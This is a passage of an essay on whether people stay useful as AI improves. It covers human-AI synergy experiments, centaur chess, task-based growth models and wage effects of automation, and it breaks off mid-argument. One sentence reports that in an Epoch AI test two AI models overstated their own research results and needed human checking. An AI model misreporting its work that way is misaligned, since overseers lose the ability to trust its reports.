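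To check for this, the inventory study compares people's results with the better of their own level and the AI's. On that stricter test, the average gain was clear for only one of the three products. The study still showed that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

How people took part also mattered. When they could only give the AI general guidance every few rounds, the results were slightly worse than when the AI had no guidance. The people "without AI" still had recommendations from a conventional ordering formula. The study also used lighter models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and a stronger model might have detected the lost orders without human help.

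Teams of people and AI also did better at trivia than either did alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the questions they answered together, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers and explanations, and then decided. In 5.5% of cases, the teams found the right answer when the players and the AI had all started out wrong, which they could not have done by choosing between the existing answers.

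The tournament's conditions favored synergy, however. Its questions were written so that people and AI could cover each other's blind spots, and its AI teammates ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were well behind the best by late 2026. The result shows that skilled people can make use of large differences between themselves and an AI, but not how often such differences occur in ordinary work.

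### One dataset, opposite conclusions

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) makes the strongest claim of synergy. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right. They estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, and that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which got an estimated 71% right.

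Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* and concluded that GPT-4o does better alone than with people. In their sample, GPT-4o alone got 88.4% and people with GPT-4o got 85.1%. Llama alone got 78.7% and people with Llama got 79.5%, which was not a significant difference.

The main disagreement is about how good the AI is by itself. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), who collected the data, had shown in *ChatBench* that this depends heavily on how the questions are asked. When GPT-4o has to reply with a single letter, it can't work through a maths problem first, and it gets only about half of the high-school and college maths questions right. When it could answer freely, it was significantly better at maths alone than with people. Riedl and Weidmann's 71% could be too low if it comes from the single-letter format.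 The 88.4% is probably too high, because Kong and colleagues counted only conversations in which the AI committed to an answer.

On maths, GPT-4o alone seems to have done better than people working with it. Synergy with the weaker model is more believable. Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't have just copied its answers. In a second dataset they looked at, people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply, and they did worse than unaided people on every question that the AI got wrong. Being able to question the AI may let people catch its errors.

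Both models in the main dataset are from 2024. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on this kind of question, so a person who is just as good at questioning them has less to correct.

Kong and colleagues also explain why combining two sources of evidence is hard. An ideal reasoner who has both her own evidence and the AI's can never do worse than either alone, because she can give the weaker evidence less weight, or none. But people tend to count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI both notice the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had noticed something different.

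In their model, the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. One can use their formula to work out how accurate the AI must become before it does better without a person who is 80% accurate alone, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | Accuracy at which the AI alone overtakes the pair |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% |

A person can still improve the answers of an AI that is almost always right if the two have mostly different evidence, but if they have mostly the same evidence, she makes its answers worse as soon as it is slightly more accurate than she is. These results depend on the model's simple assumptions, but they show why accuracy alone can't determine whether a person is worth keeping on a task.

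The people in the dataset trusted the AI too little. They gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and when they disagreed with GPT-4o they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question to pick the answer more likely to be right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised the pair's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone got 88.4%, so even if people had known better when to trust it, adding them would not have improved its accuracy.

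The same rule did worse than the real people when the AI was Llama. The people could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, but the rule could not take that reasoning into account.

### Whether people could learn to do better

Experiments may find so little synergy because they give people no chance to learn to work well with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined how the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis treated their participants. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants therefore had no way to learn when the AI tends to fail.

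Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on the answers. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, the combination had a g of around 0.12 in those studies and −0.17 in the studies without feedback. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, where the estimates were 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may mostly make answers more persuasive until people have seen how often such explanations are wrong.

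This is a good criticism of the experiments, but the evidence that feedback produces synergy is weak. None of the 74 studies directly compared people with and without feedback. The estimate of 0.3 comes from 24 results, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero.

Learning also has limits. Using data on individual tasks from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Following it more closely brings the pair up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers are wrong, which is possible only if the errors have a pattern they can recognise. A new model every few months may also undo some of what they have learned, because it may have different weaknesses.

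Still, people who work with an AI every day get much more practice than a study participant who does 30 tasks, and they often find out later whether an answer was right. The trivia players' errors on the shared questions fell from 28% to 18% within a tournament. An experiment that followed professionals using the same AI for months, and tested the AI alone throughout, would be far more informative than another single-session experiment.

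### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that are better than they are. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. The next year Kasparov played the first event in "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. A series of online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 was open to any combination of people and computers. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that the mixed teams, which chess players call centaurs, did better than both the best people and the best machines. Two amateurs won the first of these tournaments.

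A weaker player could improve a stronger chess computer's play because people could recognize the kinds of mistakes it made. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes the idea behind these early teams, in which the computer calculated tactics and checked for blunders while the person supplied long-term plans and suggested moves to examine. Computers of that period were poor at long-term planning, so a person who knew this could overrule them in positions where it mattered and otherwise follow their moves.

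Then chess programs became much stronger, including at planning. In a large open tournament in 2017, a computer playing without human help came first and the best centaur came third. One tournament doesn't prove much, but it fits Cotra's judgment that a human partner is no longer worth the money.

The best case for a remaining human contribution is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Players can choose which openings the computer examines in depth. This choice could matter because nobody can examine them all, but the results suggest that it rarely decides a game. In the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, 119 of 136 games were drawn, according to a press summary on Slashdot. We would expect two people with strong computers to draw if neither person added anything, but also if both added the same amount. Telling these apart would require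 entering a computer that plays without a person.

Shoresh offers some reason to think that some potential for complementarity remains in chess. He built simulated teams from Leela, a very strong chess program, and Maia, a program that imitates human moves, and found that such a team could in principle do better than either program alone. So the weaker, more human-like program sometimes has the better move. A real player would again face the problem of knowing when to overrule the AI, this time with a program that is hardly ever wrong.

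Centaurs were still ahead 11 years after Deep Blue's victory, so people can remain useful for years after a machine overtakes them. But the review warns against calling the history of centaur chess either a success or a failure, because people's role changed as the programs improved, from planning the game to choosing what the computer should analyse.

It is also unusually hard for a person to stay useful in chess, because everything that matters is on the board and the program has access to all of it. In Kong and colleagues' terms, the overlap is nearly complete. By contrast, a consultant may know from a lunch conversation that a client distrusts a certain supplier. Even an AI that reasons better than she does can't use that information until she shares it.

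## How tasks left to people set the value of their work

AI can write a consultant's reports, but it can't have lunch with her clients. If talking to clients is all that remains of her job, her pay might fall because she does fewer tasks. It might also rise, because the firm can now write reports for far more clients, and each of them expects a conversation. The outcome depends on how her remaining tasks complement the ones AI has taken over, and on how many other people could do those remaining tasks.

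### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the US economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary. Plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. On any single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever costs less. Here σ is below 1 and measures how readily one task can replace another, not how readily AI can replace a person.

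Suppose one task becomes free and unlimited. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the CES function for output Y is

Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × Z^ρ

where X is the output of that task, Z is the output of all the others, and a and b are constants. In a competitive market, the task's share of income, s, equals the first term's share of the sum. Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the first term shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. The second term stays as it was, at a fraction 1 − s of the old sum. So

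(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

and therefore

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of income that the unlimited tasks used to earn | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.08 |
| One third | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 5.1 |
| 50% | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 16 |
| 90% | × 2.7 | × 10 | × 10,000 |
| 99% | × 7.2 | × 100 | × 100 million |

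Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Free and unlimited software would therefore raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that all the work a person could do remotely from a computer makes up a third of output. An unlimited supply of that work would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3.

The gain in output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the tasks that become unlimited used to account for half of all income, output doubles at σ = 0.5 but is multiplied by 16 at σ = 0.8. Jones and Tonetti defend their low value with studies of how easily capital replaces labour, in which most estimates of the elasticity fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include firms that move a task from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They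 also note that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This fits their view if the economy can't use much more computing without more of everything else. It is weaker evidence about AI, which is spreading to tasks that computers could not do before.

### Who earns the gain

Once a task is free, nobody earns anything from it, and all income comes from the tasks that are still scarce. If the free tasks used to provide half of all income and σ is 0.5, income from the scarce tasks quadruples, from half of the old output to all of an output twice as large.

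Not everyone works on a scarce task, however. In the remote work example, $100 of output is initially split evenly among people who work at computers, people who do physical work and the owners of capital, so each group gets about $33. AI then makes the computer work free, and output rises to $119. If physical workers and owners still split the income evenly, each group gets about $59, 78% more than before. But the people who worked at computers get nothing. Labour as a whole receives $59 instead of $67, so total pay falls by 11% while output rises by 19%.

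The people who lost their income would look for physical work. That would raise output further but also lower the wage for physical work, which was high only because few people were doing it.

This crowding can eventually cancel the gain from scarcity. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* describes an economy in which machines learn to do more and more of the tasks. In this 2024 paper's example, total pay first rises with automation, then reaches a ceiling and falls, although output keeps growing. A simple version with σ = 0.5 shows why. Give each worker ten machines, and let a machine do any task it has mastered exactly as well as a person. If machines can do a share m of the tasks and people do the rest, output per worker is

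Y = 1 ÷ [m²/10 + (1 − m)²]

and the wage is [(1 − m) × Y]².

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Until machines can do about 70% of the tasks, automation is very good for workers, because machines supply plenty of the automated tasks and the human ones are scarce. Beyond that point, all the workers crowd into so few tasks that those tasks stop being scarce. As the automated share rises from 70% to 90%, output rises by half and the wage falls by three quarters, even though people still do a tenth of the tasks.

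Having more machines per worker delays the fall in wages but makes it steeper. With a hundred machines per worker, the wage peaks at 30 times its original level when machines can do 90% of the tasks, and is back to its original level by the time they can do 99%. So we can't infer much about wages from the existence of tasks that only people can do unless we also know how much human work those tasks can absorb.

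### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that time, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. In their model, if firms had kept improving their machines but given them no new tasks, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

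The model's projections include a feedback loop in which automation helps people find new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must still be done by people.

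These numbers are far from settled. Jones and Tonetti's January draft had 19% for 2060 instead of 13%. Jones presented new simulations in May in a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). The 2060 figure was then 15%, and growth in the faster scenario reached 13% by 2040.

The history behind the forecasts is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January draft, they call this the weak link in their results.

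In the simulations, capital's share of income rises to 100% if machines eventually do every task, but falls to zero if 3% of tasks stay with people forever. In the second case, people receive all the income because machines become so abundant that machine work is worth almost nothing. At the historical rate of progress, income per person follows nearly the same path in both cases for 75 years, so steady growth today is compatible with either outcome.

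### More time for what is left

The consultant may also become more valuable because she does her remaining tasks better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that a brilliant analysis based on worthless data is worthless. The name comes from the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over a task in such a job, the worker can spend the time she saves on her other tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

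Say her job has four tasks, and the quality of her work on each is four times the share of her time that she gives it. If she divides her time equally, each task has a quality of 1, and output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Now a machine with quality q becomes available for any of the tasks, and we ignore what it costs. If k tasks are left to her, she does each with quality 4/k, so output is

(4/k)^k × q^(4 − k)

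With one task automated, this is (4/3)³ × q, or 2.37q, which is more than 1 when q passes 0.42. At that point the machine is less than half as good at the task as she is, but the firm should still hand it over because her time is worth more on the other three. The firm should automate the second task when q passes 0.59 and the third when it passes 1. It should automate the last only when q passes 4, because with all her time on that task she does it four times as well as before.

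To see what this does to her pay, compare the firm's output with her and its output if the machine did all four tasks.

| Machine quality | Tasks left to her | Output with her | Output without her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.9 | 1 | 237 | 231 | 6 |
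| 4 | 0 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The size of these gains is unrealistic, since the example assumes that clients will pay 100 times as much for a report that is 100 times as good, but the pattern is more believable. Her work is worth the most when the machine does three of her four tasks, and it loses all of that value between q = 3 and q = 4, even though she gets no worse at her job. Partial automation can therefore raise pay a great deal before full automation removes the gain. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* makes a similar point. Once full automation becomes a credible threat, her wage is harder to predict, because her work may still be getting more valuable but the firm has a better alternative to her.

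Jones illustrates the two outcomes with radiologists and Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Self-driving cars, however, take over a driver's whole job, and Jones expects drivers' wages to fall.

The O-ring model also predicts that firms will automate in jumps. Suppose each machine costs 1.45 and has quality 1. Automating one task raises output from 1 to 2.37, a gain of 1.37, which is less than the machine costs. Automating two raises output to 4, a gain of 3, which is more than the 2.90 the two machines cost. A firm might reasonably do nothing for years and then automate half of a job at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives similar jumps from the order of tasks in a workflow, where a reliable AI can carry out several steps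 in a row.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that counting the tasks AI could do exaggerates job losses when a job's tasks depend on each other. Estimates of AI's effect on jobs often rely on such counts. Some evidence supports their argument. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues report in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) that Hampole and others found that firms want fewer workers when AI can do more of the workers' tasks on average, but may want more when AI's abilities are concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move to the rest.

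The weakest assumption in the example is that twice as much time makes the work twice as good. A consultant who already spends an hour with each client may gain little from a second hour. If quality grows only with the square root of time, so that twice the time raises it by 41%, the machine takes over her last task at q = 2 instead of q = 4. If extra time doesn't help at all, the focus mechanism disappears.

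Clients also have to want more or better work. Gans describes a lawyer who loses her routine document review to AI. She may give clients better advice and attract more of them, or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers. In the second case, the lawyers who remain could still do very interesting work.

### Whether bottlenecks last

A bottleneck task pays well because it limits total output, which also makes it the most profitable task to automate. At σ = 0.5, making the first half of the economy's tasks free doubles output, and so does going from 98% of tasks to 99%. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks.

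In Jones and Tonetti's model, nobody can go after that fortune directly, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, including tasks where better machines are almost useless. This is the first criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), and I think it is the most serious one, because companies will aim their research at the expensive bottlenecks. The essay adds that AI may improve itself in ways that a general stock of ideas can't represent, and that AI systems may act as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human workforce. It concedes that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model.

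Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a stronger feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better technology in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

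Jones agrees that the largest gains come at the end. He therefore expects them late, because he thinks the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth takes off. So the two sides mostly disagree about how quickly AI will automate the last tasks.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a reason why people could keep some work for a very long time. Their machines learn from data, and in one version of the model the share of tasks left to people shrinks according to a power law. In the simplest power law, the share is inversely proportional to the time that has passed, so if it took 20 years to fall to 10%, it would take another 20 to reach 5% and 40 more to reach 2.5%. But long-run wages in this model stagnate while growth explodes, so lasting human tasks don't guarantee rising pay.

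### The price of the last few errors

Li and colleagues give a different reason to expect people to keep part of the work. AI models become more accurate with more data and computing power, but each improvement costs more than the one before. A firm that can cheaply build a good system may therefore find it far too expensive to make it nearly perfect.

Suppose a factory spends $200,000 a year on inspectors who look for defects in photos of its products. A system that handles 90% of the photos correctly costs $1,000 a year, and each halving of its errors multiplies the price by ten. Inspectors deal with the photos it gets wrong. At 90% accuracy, the system and the inspectors together cost $21,000. At 95% they cost $20,000, $10,000 for each. At 97.5% the system alone costs $100,000, so the factory stops at 95% and keeps some of its inspectors indefinitely.

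Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurate the work must be. An individual firm could profitably automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the labour cost of these tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run as well.

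I find this convincing for a single firm with its own system, but much less so for AI that many firms share. If 100 factories split the price of the inspection system, the cheapest choice moves from 95% to 97.5%, where each factory pays $1,000 for the system and $5,000 for people. That is still partial automation, but it leaves one inspector where there used to be forty. Li and colleagues also find that sharing greatly expands what is worth automating, and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic spread their costs over very many customers. The example also favors the inspectors by assuming they can tell which photos the system got wrong, which the experiments with physicians suggest is hard.

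### A proof from a machine

Mathematics shows how quickly the human part of a job can change. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and it was thought to take about n² steps for n numbers. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and it was thought to take about n³ steps for n points. The paper lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

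An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Two computer scientists, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, then simplified and strengthened it. They removed unnecessary machinery the model had invented, replaced a method that relied on random choices with one that didn't, and added missing citations. They also made the proof readable to people outside their specialty and extended it to a problem that may be harder.

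People had also done a lot beforehand. Vassilevska Williams had suggested the same approach to her students years before the model succeeded with it, and one of them had tried it on a few cases but stopped when it didn't work.

The result has almost no direct practical use. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no other overhead. The result is valuable for what people learn from it. Researchers had relied on the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard, and they now have to work out how much of those arguments still holds. A clear explanation is therefore worth a lot, and by the weak-link argument it should be worth more as AI produces more proofs.

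Later the same month, however, Anthropic published a proof that needed less from people. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a well-known kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and the proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The text is mostly AI-generated, and human understanding of it is listed on the page as "some parts".

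A computer could check this proof, and AI could write most of it. People can't delegate understanding, so it remains a bottleneck, but only for those who want to understand the proof. A company that just needs a correct algorithm can use one that no person has ever fully followed, and it has no reason to pay a mathematician to explain it.

### AI that does AI research

AI research matters more for the long-tail argument, because automating it could speed up the automation of everything else. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People led the rest and supervised Claude's work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it could be quite inaccurate.

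Under the weak-link formula, even if 26% of Anthropic's research spending had gone to tasks that then became free and unlimited, its research output would rise by only 35% at σ = 0.5, or 14% at σ = 0.3. The people who lead the tasks that made up the other 74% would be more valuable than before. If the share were 90% instead of 26%, output would rise tenfold at σ = 0.5, or 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3.

The speed of the change is harder to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. In their data, machines take over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, and about 4% in the computer industry. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. Leading a project under supervision falls well short of automating it, but if even a tenth of that rise was real automation, the pace was about 5% a year. That is faster than in any industry they studied.

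Coming up with a good idea still seems to be a human strength. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. Of the two models that had never seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results, so someone also had to check their claims.

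In the O-ring example, a machine with 15% of a person's quality would not be good enough to take over even the first of the four tasks. A lab in this position should let AI run the experiments and give its best researchers more time to think about which ones to run. It is unclear how long that advice will hold. Two newer models did better on Epoch's test without fully solving it, but they already knew about the human method. To find out whether they could have invented it, Epoch would need to test them on a discovery that people made after the models' training ended.

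## Which human skills gain value from AI

In Epoch's test, AI models could run experiments but were poor at finding a new method worth testing. If that continues, researchers who are good at choosing experiments should gain from AI, and those who are mainly good at running them should lose. Economists' models of which skills gain more generally give different answers because they make different assumptions about what AI leaves for people to do.

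### Seeing an opportunity and knowing what to do

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides mental work into three skills. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out work, such as the calculations and drawings for a new product. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see what could be started or improved. Payoff judgment is the ability to know which action suits a situation, such as which treatment to give once the diagnosis is known.

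Take a designer who improves a product step by step. At each step she sees another possible improvement with probability γ (gamma), and she stops when she sees none. Each improvement is worth M, after subtracting the cost of her effort. With probability γ she therefore gains M and is back where she started, so the expected value of her work is V = γ × (M + V), or

V = γM ÷ (1 − γ)

A designer with γ = 0.5 can expect to make one improvement, and one with γ = 0.8 can expect four. If design software raises M from $100 to $150, the first designer's work rises in value from $100 to $150 and the second's from $400 to $600. The software is worth four times as much to the designer who sees more opportunities. In this model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool, because the tool makes each opportunity more valuable.

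Payoff judgment gains value from AI only if people are right more often with the tool than without it, as the physicians who used CORA were. Suppose one physician knows the right treatment for 90% of conditions and another for 50%, and a correct diagnosis followed by the right treatment is worth $1,000. If both diagnose correctly 70% of the time, their work is worth $630 and $350 per patient, a difference of $280. An AI that raises their accuracy to 85% increases the difference to $340. But physicians with AI may also put less effort into the diagnosis. If their accuracy drops to 65% as a result, the difference shrinks to $260, though they may still prefer to use the AI because it saves them so much work.

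Implementation skill loses value because the tool helps most where that skill is lowest. This could explain why novices gained most in the customer support study. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues solve in full, a worker with half as much implementation skill as another gets twice the benefit from the tool on each opportunity. The invented numbers below follow their formula.

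| Tool | Skilled worker | Half as skilled, same judgment | Equally skilled, sees twice as many opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800 | $400 | $1,600 |
| Fair | $900 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Good | $1,000 | $800 | $2,000 |

As the tool improves, the gap due to skill falls from $400 to $200, while the gap due to judgment grows from $800 to $1,000. If workers differ mostly in implementation skill, inequality first falls and later rises. The equalising effect found in early AI studies might therefore be temporary.

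The evidence for this is thin, because hardly any study measures the three skills separately. The closest study that Agrawal and colleagues found is an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen students in a university debating competition. It helped weaker debaters argue more clearly and stronger ones improve their credibility, rebuttals and quality of argument. One can read clarity as implementation and the rest as judgment, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Research on Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap motion-sensing camera, also fits the model. After its release, specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who were good at spotting uses for it benefited.

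### When AI has judgment too

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from their model that better tools can make full automation less attractive. They assume that an automated system uses judgment that someone fixed in advance, so it can at best match a person's judgment. If a person spots the next improvement 80% of the time and the system 72% of the time, the formula gives a value of 4M for the person's work and 2.57M for the system's. The system is 10% less likely to spot an improvement, but its work is worth 36% less because each missed improvement also rules out those that would have followed. Better tools widen this gap because, in the model, they help the person but don't improve the automated system.

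This describes older software well, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 much less well. An agent looks at the result of each step before choosing the next, and a better model improves both the tool and the automated system. The paper acknowledges that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment. The formula favours AI just as much if AI has the better judgment. A system that identified the next improvement 88% of the time would produce 7.33M, or 83% more than the person.

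Current AI has both kinds of judgment, but unevenly. Fable 5.2 showed some opportunity judgment when it picked a business to launch, but its predecessor, Fable 5, did badly at inventing a training method. Payoff judgment is also uneven. Physicians did not clearly improve on GPT-4's choice of treatments, yet the much newer GPT-6 Astra ruined an experiment at Epoch by choosing one setting badly.

A person's judgment can add a lot of value even when an AI's judgment is better. Suppose M is $100 and an AI finds the next improvement 80% of the time, so it produces $400 alone. A designer who finds it 50% of the time would produce just $100 alone. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them finds the improvement 90% of the time, and together they produce $900, which is $500 more than the AI produces alone. But if the AI finds everything she does, she adds nothing. So opportunity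 judgment reliably keeps its value only for people who notice things that AI misses.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, look at the tasks in a job rather than a person's mental skills. In their model, the effect of automation depends on whether it removes a job's simpler tasks or its more expert ones. Their main example compares the inflation-adjusted wages of two kinds of American clerk who both lost much of their routine work to computers.

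| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping and filing. The clerks who remained spent more of their time finding out why accounts didn't match, which requires training. Wages for accounting clerks rose by 39%, and the number of clerks fell by 32%.

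Computers took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work, such as working out prices and keeping track of stock. That left counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Because many more people could now take the job, the number of clerks rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%, while the average American wage rose by roughly a quarter. Taxi drivers' wages also fell, and their numbers grew substantially, when satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*.

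The model relies on three main assumptions. First, each worker must be able to do every task that remains in the job. Second, tasks run from easy to hard on a single scale, so anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. Third, customers buy a lot more of an occupation's output when it gets cheaper, so higher productivity doesn't by itself reduce employment.

These assumptions explain the inventory clerks better than the accounting clerks. Removing a job's hardest task lets more people qualify, whereas removing an easy task disqualifies nobody who could already do the hard ones. That would explain why the number of accounting clerks didn't grow, but it is less clear why it fell by a third. Perhaps many clerks in 1980 did mainly simple work, contrary to the first assumption, and lost their jobs when computers took it over. Autor and Thompson mention another possibility, which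 is that businesses need only so much accounting, so more productive clerks meant fewer clerks. In that case the third assumption fails, and automating easy tasks hurts workers more than the model predicts.

The wage figures also don't track individual workers, so the typical accounting clerk in 2018 may have earned more because the job paid better or because a more qualified person was doing it. Autor and Thompson can't confidently separate the two explanations. If hours per worker stayed the same, the combined pay of all accounting clerks fell by about 5%, while that of inventory clerks more than doubled.

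The pattern holds beyond the two examples. Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, assuming that expert work needs rare, field-specific words. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 1.8% higher wages and 5.1% lower employment, compared with other occupations over the same decade. But changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the variation in wage growth, so they predict the future of any one job poorly.

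Autor and Thompson apply the model to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Writing routine code is a minor part of a senior software engineer's job, so an AI that does it should raise her pay by leaving her more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing routine code is the most expert part of the job, so the model predicts lower pay but possibly more jobs, as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but have little technical training. In medicine, an AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' wages and raise those of nurse practitioners, if the law lets nurse practitioners take on the work.

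The effect on expertise can also change direction within one occupation. Amazon's inventory software made warehouse work simpler and less expert. Robots could now eliminate more than half a million of those jobs, but the ones that remain could be more technical and better paid.

These predictions all assume that people will still have work to do. In the model, every job contains simple tasks that machines never take over, so workers whose expertise becomes obsolete can always find work that requires no expertise. This is plausible for shelving stock, at least until robots improve. It is much less plausible for office work, because AI can often already do simple office tasks like formatting a document or arranging a meeting. A junior engineer who loses her most expert task might then have no simple tasks left to do.

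### Knowing what AI doesn't know

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) model production as requiring several kinds of knowledge, instead of using a single scale from easy to hard. AI may be ahead of people in one kind and behind in another. Their original result was that AI lowers total labour income when it improves in areas where it is worse than people, and raises it when it improves in areas where it is already better. An AI that starts behind in everything and gradually improves would therefore first lower labour income and then raise it, which is the valley in the title.

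In the July 2026 version, the second half of that result still holds, but the first half now depends on how well people and AI can combine their knowledge. The wage depends on the chance that a person solves a problem after AI has failed.

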